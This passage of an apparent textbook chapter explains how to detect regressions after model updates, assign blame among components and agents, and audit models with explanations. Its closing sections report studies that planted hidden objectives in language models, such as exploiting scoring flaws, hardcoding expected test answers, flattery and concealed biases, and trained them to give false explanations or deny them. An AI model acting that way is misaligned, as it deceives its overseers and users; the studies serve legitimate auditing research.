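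Smaller updates caused fewer regressions. When Gemini 3.7 Flash was updated to 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of grades regressed under the direct prompt. Going back to an older version can also cause regressions. Updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 caused 6.7% of grades to regress, but the reverse change caused 21.8% to regress, because the newer version was right much more often.

Yu and colleagues also used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify regressions within the Gemini Flash family. In 18.3% of the regressions with the list of questions, the newer version reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. A program that reads only the grade would record the wrong result. The researchers checked only 50 of these classifications by hand, so the exact share is uncertain. Auditors who use a language model to score test results should watch for the same problem, because an update to the grader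 can change the measured failure rate of an unchanged system.

### Predicting which cases will regress

If a deployer could tell which cases a model handles worse after an update, the deployer could send those cases to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu (August 2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of small open models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signs, such as the new version's confidence in its answer, can be measured from one version alone. Others measure how much the two versions differ in the probability they assign to the same text.

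They scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip above a random case that did not flip, so guessing scores 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on only the questions that the old version had answered correctly. In use, nobody knows which questions those are. On all questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence indicates that the new version is wrong, but the old version was often wrong on the same question. Comparing the two versions helped more often on harder mathematics and programming, though the best sign differed between updates.

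Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version. This repairs some negative flips but loses cases that only the new version gets right. One of the three examples they discuss gave a clear net gain, 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming tasks, or about three tasks. They chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a deployer should expect a smaller gain. Computing the signs also requires access to a model's internal probabilities or other intermediate values, which the suppliers of closed models don't expose.

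### Training a new version to keep old successes

Developers can try to prevent negative flips during training. Bansal and colleagues change the training loss L, which measures how wrong the new version is on an example, to

L_c = (1 + λ) · L if the old version got the example right, and L otherwise.

With λ = 1, an error on an example that the old version got right counts double. In their experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. An alternative is to train the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, although this also makes it more likely to repeat the old one's mistakes. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how Xie and colleagues started with a fixed upper limit on the negative flip rate, then relaxed it into an extra term in the training loss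 that rewards such imitation.

Such methods reduce flips without eliminating them. Cacioli reports that Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) cut negative flips in language models by up to 40% with an adapter, a small trained addition to the model. In the example of 1,000 items, a 40% cut would leave 36 of the 60 flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports fewer flips with equal or better accuracy, but only for image classification.

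A hospital could use these methods on its own risk score. It depends on the supplier to use them on the hosted language model, and the supplier would have to choose which successes to preserve without having seen the hospital's cases.

### Testing an update on the deployer's own cases

The hospital can still test the supplier's update. A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that a deployer runs again whenever something changes, and a release gate blocks an update if the results are not good enough. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests grouping the cases by risk, with a separate threshold for each group. In its example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted data every time, and commit no security violations. Separate thresholds prevent an improvement in one group from hiding a regression in another. Once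 somebody has written down the requirement that advice to call a doctor comes first, the hospital could use one group of cases to check it.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on several of Anthropic's Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. They found more changes in tasks that required structured data than in those involving databases or authentication. This small trial shows that grouped tests can reveal regressions, but it does not measure how many they miss. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and had no way to measure how much relevant behaviour their prompts covered.

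Chance also affects which versions pass a gate. Suppose a version must pass at least 95 of 100 independent cases. A version that passes 97% of such cases in the long run would fail the gate about 8% of the time, and one that passes 93% would get through about 29% of the time. Using more cases reduces both error rates.

A deployer can also create apparent regressions by keeping only the cases the old version passed. Suppose the old version has a 90% chance of getting each of 100 cases right, and the hospital keeps the 90 that this version passes on the first run. If the hospital runs the same version on those 90 again, about 9 will fail, giving an apparent negative flip rate of 10% even though the model hasn't changed. Running the old version twice before testing the new one would show how many flips to expect from chance.

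Large test suites need automatic scoring, which may disagree with human judgement. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) calibrated automatic scores against a limited number of human judgements to choose replacement models for a question-answering service at Verint that handles 5.3 million interactions a month. Calibrating scores this way makes frequent testing practical, but people need to recheck the calibration if the automatic scorer changes.

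### Pinned versions, silent changes and retirement

A release gate works only if the deployer controls when an update takes effect. Many deployers try to ensure this by pinning, or requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of the latest one. This prevents an announced upgrade from reaching users before anyone has tested it. But *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that a dated name does not guarantee an unchanged configuration. A supplier can change how it runs a model and still regard it as the same model.

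Outsiders have looked for such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted model services over more than four months. The checks recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to a single piece of text, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, and whose users might have expected more stability. Two suppliers declined to share details about suspected changes. Different probabilities do not necessarily mean worse answers, but a deployer can use them to decide when to rerun its regression suite. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs no internal probabilities and costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives, which makes continuous monitoring more practical.

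Chishti and colleagues found that a database function from one Claude model passed every test one day and failed a test the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the model, but its answers also varied between runs, so random variation could have caused the difference.

Pinning stops working when the supplier retires the version. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied public code changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, though not all of the applications had broken by then. Reviewers classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to working products, while 45% looked like planned changes and didn't mention a breakdown.

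Longer notice seems to help. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, 89% of changes came late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services. But leaving the OpenAI service required developers to rewrite code, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead. Kim also found that software for switching between models reduced the work but did not make developers switch sooner. Only 4.5% of the descriptions of code changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, though some developers may have tested without saying so.

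Reviewers found silent failures, in which the application hid the shutdown from its users, in 14 of 180 genuine migrations. In one case, error-handling code returned the same answer every time, so an application that identified dog breeds labeled every dog a golden retriever. A regression suite that ran only before planned updates would have missed this failure, because the application's own code had not changed.

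Deployers can avoid having a model retired by its supplier if they run an open-weight model on their own computers, provided they can afford the equipment and the model is good enough. They then have to handle security and maintenance themselves. With a hosted model, they can measure negative flips only while the old version is available, unless they have stored its answers. The hospital would therefore need to run its regression suite several times on the current version and store the results before the supplier announces a shutdown.

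## Experiments that alter one component among several

When a regression suite finds a wrong summary, the hospital still has to decide which part of its assistant to repair. Researchers call this blame assignment. Checking each component's output is often not enough, because a component may have received bad input, and a later component may correct its mistakes. A more direct method is to change one component, leave the others unchanged and measure the final result.

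The effect of a repair can depend on what else the hospital repairs. Suppose the assistant gets 100 summaries wrong. The retriever alone causes 40 of these failures, and the language model alone causes 20. In the other 40, each makes a mistake serious enough to spoil the summary. Repairing only the retriever corrects 40 summaries and repairing only the language model corrects 20, but repairing both corrects all 100. When there is a safeguard, one repair can instead make another unnecessary. If a summary goes wrong only when the retriever omits a result and a checker misses the omission, repairing either component is enough.

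### Repairing an image-captioning system by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tried this method on software that captions photographs using three trained components. A visual detector has a vocabulary of 1,000 words and lists those it associates with a photograph. A language model, much simpler than today's, turns the listed words into the 500 most likely captions without access to the photograph. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and chooses one.

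Building better components would have taken a lot of engineering, so the researchers simulated the repairs by paying online workers to correct each component's output. Workers first rated the captions of 1,000 photographs. They then corrected the detector's word lists, the researchers ran the rest of the software on the corrected lists, and workers rated the new captions. To simulate a better language model, workers who could not see the photograph marked implausible or badly written captions for removal. To simulate a better reranker, workers picked the best of its top ten captions. A caption counted as satisfactory if most workers rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

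| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the designers had expected to be the best component to improve. The reranker comes last, so no later component can undo its improvements. But it can only choose among the captions it receives, and for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found no good caption in the top ten.

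Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, whether or not workers had also corrected the objects. The differences were only 7 and 11 photographs in 1,000 and could be chance, but individual cases show how a better component can harm the result. Given correct activities, the language model sometimes wrote nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". The detector had listed "computer" for a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead, which made a worse caption than before.

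Other repairs had no effect because a later component could not use them. The language model could not write a suitable caption for one unusual scene with a horse, although the detector had listed the horse from the start. Nushi and colleagues concluded that a better detector would need a better language model to go with it.

The complete experiment cost $1,850, including $900 for the language model, the least useful component to repair. The gains are probably larger than engineers could achieve, because an improved detector would still make mistakes. Nushi and colleagues suggest simulating these mistakes by applying only some of the workers' corrections. The method also requires people to understand what passes between components. Clinicians could correct the notes that the hospital's retriever returns, but not the several thousand numbers that one neural network passes to another.

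### Choosing a model for each step

Developers who build a system from several language-model calls can use a different model for each step, so ten models and six steps give a million combinations. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the model for one step at a time, using another language model to judge how well each candidate performs that step.

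They prove that this finds the best combination if the ranking of models for one step does not depend on the models used elsewhere, a better model at one step never harms another step, and better steps make a better system. They acknowledge that these do not always hold, and the conditions fail in the teddy bear case.

One experiment shows why judging a system by its final answer alone can mislead. The system has to find one entry in a table of 200 and then solve the problem in it, such as "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but got the comparison wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the problems without error but could not reliably find the entry. Either model did poorly when used for both steps, but using Claude to find the entry and Gemini to solve the problem gave perfect results.

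A search that changed one model at a time and scored only the final answers often missed the combination that worked. Suppose it starts with Gemini finding the entry and Claude doing the calculation. Replacing only the first model gives the right entry but a wrong calculation, and replacing only the second gives a correct calculation on the wrong entry. Neither change improves the final answer, so the search stops without trying both. Scoring each step separately solved the problem.

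*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) cites this work as showing that the best choice for each component does not always produce the best system. The table experiment supports a narrower point, because the best model for each step did produce the best system there. The captioning experiment is better evidence, as are the cases in *Fixes That Fail* where a more accurate upstream model made a downstream model perform worse.

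### Repairing groups of agents

In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents share a task by exchanging messages. One may plan a program, another write it and a third review it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building such systems and sorted the failures into 14 modes. Some modes come from the system's design, such as agents failing to follow the task's instructions or recognize when to stop. Others arise between agents, such as one withholding information that another needs. The rest are failures to check the work, such as ending a task without verifying the result.

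Three annotators reached an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of labels on which annotators agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two annotators each find a failure mode in 10% of traces, they will agree on 82% of traces by chance, so a kappa of 0.88 requires agreement on about 98%. This is a strong result, but it comes from only 15 traces. A mode that occurs in 2% of traces has a 74% chance of not appearing in 15 at all. A language model labelled most of the other traces, and its agreement with human annotators was lower, at 0.77.

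The number of failure modes also depends on how researchers define the categories. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, apparently an earlier version of the work, has 18 modes in four categories, while the later version has three categories.

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the frameworks. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, they rewrote the prompts to keep agents in their roles. In a separate test, they changed the structure so that work went back for revision until a senior agent approved it. In AG2, they added a verification section to the prompt for mathematics problems, and separately tried a new structure with a solver, a programmer and a verifier.

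| Version | ChatDev, programming | AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompts | 34.4% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

Both repairs helped ChatDev, but it still failed most of the tasks. The percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so the two repairs differ by only two tasks. In AG2, the new structure added less than a point with GPT-4 and more than four with GPT-4o. A developer who tested the structure only with GPT-4 might have rejected it, even though it would have helped more after an update to GPT-4o.

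*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that, with newer models, some of the 14 modes do not distinguish failures from successes. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful traces and 59% of its failed ones. Repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem, so preventing it could make the agent worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers cannot use the taxonomy to predict a system's most likely failure modes from its design alone. The paper also cites evidence that a single agent with the same tools and information often does as well as a group, at much lower cost. In such cases, the best repair may be to remove the other agents.

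### Planting one error

Researchers can also deliberately damage one component and track the effects. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in a group standing instructions that contained a plausible but outdated notice about a data source moving. They tested six frameworks with three or four agents each, and counted an agent as affected if its output repeated or relied on the notice. By the end, every agent was affected in five frameworks, and an average of 89.2% were affected in the sixth, LangChain. Several groups included a reviewer, which did not reliably stop the error.

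Two of the frameworks have a coordinator that passes work to the other agents and collects their results. Planting the error in the coordinator affected every agent, but planting it in a worker gave rates of only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. If these are shares of four agents, one affected agent would be 25%, so even the worker with the false instruction often did not pass it on.

These results do not show how often an ordinary mistake would spread. Developers train agents to follow their instructions, and the agents may have had no information that contradicted the notice. When the researchers put a bare false claim in a message instead, it rarely reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where the claim did so in 46.7% of runs.

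Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the error at round *t*, then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) · [1 − Π(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product runs over all agents *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. β is the chance that one affected agent passes the error to a reader in a round, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops it. In a separate experiment with a meaningless code word and five agents that all read one another's messages, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. At that β, a given reader would have a 37% chance of picking up the word from one affected agent and an 84% chance (1 − 0.63⁴) if four agents repeated it.

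Xie and colleagues derive a warning rule from this model, which is that an error should grow at first if βρ > δ. The spectral radius of the network, ρ, measures how strongly messages feed back through loops. It is 4 for five agents who all read one another, but 0 for a one-way chain, because a chain has no loops. The rule therefore gives no warning for a chain, although the planted notice passed along the chains in the experiments. Xie and colleagues regard the rule as a rough guide, not a calibrated predictor. An auditor should not treat a value below the threshold as evidence that errors will stay contained.

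The researchers also built software that sits between the agents, splits messages into separate claims, checks them and blocks false ones. When the researchers planted misleading messages, the software kept the error out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strict it was. When agents reviewed their own messages instead, the success rate was 32%. Removing only the software's ability to block or return a message cut its success rate to 3.1%, barely above the 2.2% without any protection. A hospital that adds a checker to its assistant therefore needs to test both whether the checker detects errors and whether the system then stops them from spreading. The strictest setting also processed about 4.5 times as much text per usable result as self-review.

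### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a real failure, nobody knows at first where the error started. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines failure attribution as finding the earliest step in a trace whose error causes the system to fail. Step accuracy is the share of traces in which a method finds that step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it finds the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

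*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared several methods and found that all of them had much lower step accuracy than agent accuracy. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since in a trace of 50 steps divided equally among four agents, a random guess has a 25% chance of finding the agent and a 2% chance of finding the step. The gap still matters because an engineer who knows only which agent failed has about a dozen steps to examine.

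It can also be uncertain which step caused a failure. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure, using a simulated repair on one case. Suppose the hospital's retriever omits a blood result and a checker fails to notice. Correcting either step would have fixed the summary, and the definition selects the retriever because it comes first. The hospital might still do better to repair the checker, because a repaired checker could catch other omissions too.

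Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether a correction worked. If a group of agents succeeds at a task in 40% of attempts, restarting a failed run from an early step will often produce a success without any correction. An investigator therefore needs to restart the run several times with the correction and several times without it. If 70% of the corrected restarts succeed and 40% of the others do, the correction accounts for 30 percentage points of the success rate.

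Building test sets for this task is difficult for the same reasons. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for the decisive step as costly and often ambiguous, since identifying that step may require expert knowledge. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when given identical information. A method's accuracy therefore partly measures how well it matches the annotators' choices.

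Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that a language model's internal activations only weakly separate the original error from other steps, so they trained another model to make the difference clearer. Zhu (2026) reports in *StepFinder* that a small specialised method found the failing step more accurately than methods that prompt a language model to read the trace, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

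Zhu tested this on Who&When, a widely used collection of failed traces. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes it as 184 traces from agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer agents make fewer basic mistakes and can work for much longer, so the causes of their failures may be harder to find. *DCFA* notes that existing methods do worse on long traces. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), most of these methods also ignore how the agents are connected, even though an error from a coordinator can spread much further than one from a worker.

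### Larger systems and unexpected faults

Most of these experiments used small systems. A system with three components has three pairs that could interact badly, while one with 20 has 190. An experimenter can test every combination of repairs to three components in eight runs (2³), but 20 components would require more than a million (2²⁰). Stronger models reduce this number only if developers use them to replace several components with one.

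Stronger models also can't correct an error they have no evidence of. A better agent might reject an absurd claim in a message, but an outdated notice about a data source can be plausible. To find the mistake, the agent needs access to the current source and a reason to check it.

The experimenters also knew which parts their systems contained. Nushi and colleagues' method requires a diagram of the components and their connections, and it does not handle loops. At the hospital, such a diagram would omit the bed-planning office, so the experiment would miss any harm a repair caused there.

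Planted faults have a similar limitation, since an experimenter has to choose them. For example, Paul and Nandy planted 23 faults in one six-component system, each representing a failure mode they had already identified. Natural failures can be much rarer than the ones an experimenter would choose. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed traces into 11 broader categories and 26 detailed ones. Random samples of 50 traces contained every broader category but on average only 80.8% of the detailed ones. Even 2,000 traces did not always contain all 26. One of the rarest categories was an agent misreading a tool's output, which in a hospital could be a blood result.

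## Tests of whether explanations of a single model reveal faults

An engineer who suspects one component can inspect it instead of replacing it and rerunning the whole system. If the component is a trained model, this usually means producing an explanation of its output. To test how well such explanations reveal faults, researchers plant faults in models and count how often people or automated auditors find them.

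### Feature attribution and internal interpretability

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. In a linear model, the contribution of input *i* can be *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is the input's weight, *x*ᵢ its value and *b*ᵢ a reference value, such as the average for past patients. For neural networks, gradient methods measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this measurement over several noisy copies of the input. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near the case in question. For photographs, the result is shown as a heat map over the pixels. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) caution in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that such an explanation may not be faithful to the model, and that several methods can give different but valid accounts of the same output.

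Internal interpretability, also known as mechanistic interpretability, examines a model's weights and activations to explain how it produces its outputs. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations, such as whether an agent is about to use a tool. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A person or another model then labels the features. In steering, researchers add a chosen pattern to the activations and observe how the output changes. All three methods need white-box access, which the hospital has only for its own risk score.

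### A blood result in the wrong unit

The kidneys remove creatinine from the blood, so a high level can mean that they are failing. Some laboratories report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and others in micromoles per litre (µmol/L), and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. Suppose the hospital's risk score is designed for mg/dL, but a software change makes the laboratory send µmol/L instead. The score would then receive 88.4 for a normal level of 1.0 mg/dL.

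Suppose also that the score adds 0.6 to a patient's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), for every mg/dL above 1.0, and treats any value above 5 as 5 to limit the effect of extreme results. A patient whose other readings imply a risk of 3% has log-odds of −3.48. The misread creatinine adds 0.6 × (5 − 1) = 2.4, raising the log-odds to −1.08 and the risk to 25%. An attribution lists creatinine first, with a contribution of +2.4. The attribution is correct, because the risk would return to 3% if creatinine were 1.0. Inspecting the model's weights would reveal no fault either, since a patient with a true level of 88.4 mg/dL should get a high score.

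The explanation can make the mistake look reasonable. A nurse who is used to µmol/L will recognise 88.4 as a normal result, and may conclude that the model has found a pattern that people miss. An auditor who compared explanations for many patients would be more likely to notice the mistake, because almost every result in µmol/L is above 5, so creatinine would add 2.4 for nearly everyone. But a mix-up in the other direction might not show in the explanation at all. If the score were designed for µmol/L, a dangerous 5.0 mg/dL would be treated as 5.0 µmol/L, far below normal, and creatinine would add nothing to the risk.

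To locate the fault, the auditor needs records from both sides of the component boundary:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| The laboratory's original result | Creatinine 88.4 µmol/L |
| The retriever's message to the risk score | Creatinine 88.4 |
| The risk score's input specification | Creatinine in mg/dL |
| The explanation of the score | Creatinine +2.4, the largest contribution |

An auditor can find the mismatch by comparing the laboratory's result with the input specification. A trace with only the retriever's message would not be enough, because the retriever dropped the unit. The auditor can confirm the diagnosis by converting the value and recalculating the score, which lowers the predicted risk from 25% to 3%.

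### Whether people notice planted faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) divides faults into defects in the training data, in the model's parameters, and in the inputs that the finished model receives. The last category includes inputs prepared the wrong way, as in the creatinine example, but the paper's experiments in that category used only unfamiliar images.

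In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of sky and bamboo alone with 97% accuracy. Heat maps produced by attribution methods highlighted the backgrounds, but they were less useful for other faults. When 10% of the training pictures had the wrong label, the heat maps for those pictures looked much like the ones from a correctly trained network. Some attribution methods also produced nearly the same heat map after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random ones.

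The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and the heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, depending on the attribution method. Most participants noticed that the second model's heat maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, whereas a nurse cannot tell by looking at a patient whether a predicted 24-hour risk of 25% is wrong.

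Participants in that study could recognise a suspicious background once they saw it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) varied whether people knew what to look for. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The researchers planted one in X-rays and dog photographs by adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They counted a model as faulty only if it moved more than 85% of images from other classes into that class when the planted signal was added to them.

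In the part of the study with human participants, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers. The researchers told only one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some saw TCAV scores, which measure how much an output depends on a user-specified concept, and some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

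| Participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who did not know about the signals, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which suggests doubt but not rejection. The influential training images lowered the sound model's rating by as much. Only people who knew about the signals and had TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV requires the user to specify a concept, so an auditor could test for a hospital's tag only after thinking to look for one. The heat maps gave false alarms, often highlighting a tag even when the model did not rely on it.

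*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the more favourable view that some explanations may help detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. A good score would mean that the explanation contains a sign of the fault, but a person could still overlook that sign.

### When a model can explain itself

A language model can also describe its own reasoning, and if the description is accurate, an auditor may not need internal tools. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated evidence from a model's explanations from evidence found with internal tools. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow hidden yes-or-no rules with one to four conditions. A rule might be to violate a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. A third of the copies also learned to explain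 their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

GPT-5.1 then received ten of a copy's decisions and at most one other source of evidence, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 applied this rule to predict the copy's decisions in 90 other cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of error of about 2 percentage points.

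| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (a gradient-based attribution) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The copies' own explanations worked best when they were truthful. When they were not, relevance patching was the most useful addition, improving results by about 4 points. Its lead grew to about 10 points when GPT-5.1 saw only three decisions. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how a model's internal features affect one another, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient methods measure whether an input affects the decision, while most of the other methods mainly reflect which input it is. For rules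 with four conditions, all the methods scored about 57% to 61%, not far above guessing.

They also derive a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let D be the observed decisions, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The gain in the best achievable accuracy is then at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If an auditor could learn the same things by asking the model, I is zero and the tool cannot help. Comparing a tool only with a weak set of questions can therefore make it look better than it is.

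### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score its answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. This is some of the best evidence that an audit can uncover an objective that a model hides. It is weaker evidence for tools that examine a model's internals, because the same study also introduced a technique that uses only prompts.

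People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the challenge to an automated auditor with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, and it also uncovered a hidden goal. In one example, evidence from a model's internals suggested that it recommended bottled water too often, and the auditor then checked this by testing the model's behaviour.

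Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An automated auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

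| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three special prompting techniques, such as writing the start of the model's reply | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and one of the same techniques, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and steering of the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour. With the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate by an average of 6.7 points for versions that learned the behaviour from documents and 0.9 points for versions that learned it from conversations. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 points, respectively.

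Internal tools helped the auditor with one version of the model but not with another. The first version was sceptical of AI regulation, which the auditor discovered in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. The auditor succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features related to regulation and so prompted it to ask about the subject. But two of the prompting techniques with varied prompts succeeded in 15. The second version gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No internal tool helped there, but when the auditor had the model write the user's next message, the model wrote as people who claimed to work for Anthropic.

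Sometimes the auditor had the evidence but didn't use it. One version cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic questions about code and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty made versions admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. A more capable auditor might make better use of the tools, but the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports no clear gain for automated auditors from tools such as activation oracles, which describe a model's activations in words.

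How researchers plant a fault also affects which tools succeed. In clinical models with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how often an auditor without internal tools found it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that tools that help with planted behaviours may not help with those that arise naturally.

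### Faults planted in clinical risk models

Queries also did better in a test closer to the hospital's risk score. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used data from a stroke trial to train eight models that predict death or disability. They made 24 copies, each with one of three flaws: it underestimated the risk for one group of patients (for example, predicting 14% instead of 30%), reversed the effect of a risk factor, or made the risk jump suddenly at an arbitrary value. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, and could only submit invented patients and read the predictions.

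The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and missed only the smallest reversal. A program Liu and Yang wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The auditor's prompt also named the kinds of problem to look for, so the experiment does not show how well it would find a kind the prompt did not name. In a side test on two neural networks, access to the weights barely improved the auditor's description of what they computed.

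False alarms were a greater problem. The auditor listed an average of 17 problems per run for models with no planted flaw. Many were small irregularities that the models did have, but 15% of all the reports that Liu and Yang could check described something they did not find in the model. In most runs on flawed models, the auditor listed the planted flaw first, which would help a reader with little time.

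This kind of audit would have missed the creatinine fault. The auditor would have followed the input specification and submitted creatinine in mg/dL, and the risk score would have responded correctly.

### Individual decisions and the search for faults

Some researchers in medicine doubt that explanations can justify relying on a model's output for an individual patient. Liu and Yang say that explanations can mislead, citing Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), whose title refers to the "false hope" of current explainable AI in health care. Brundage and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2020. The creatinine example supports these doubts even though its explanation is accurate, because a nurse who knows that creatinine raised the score still doesn't know whether the score is right.

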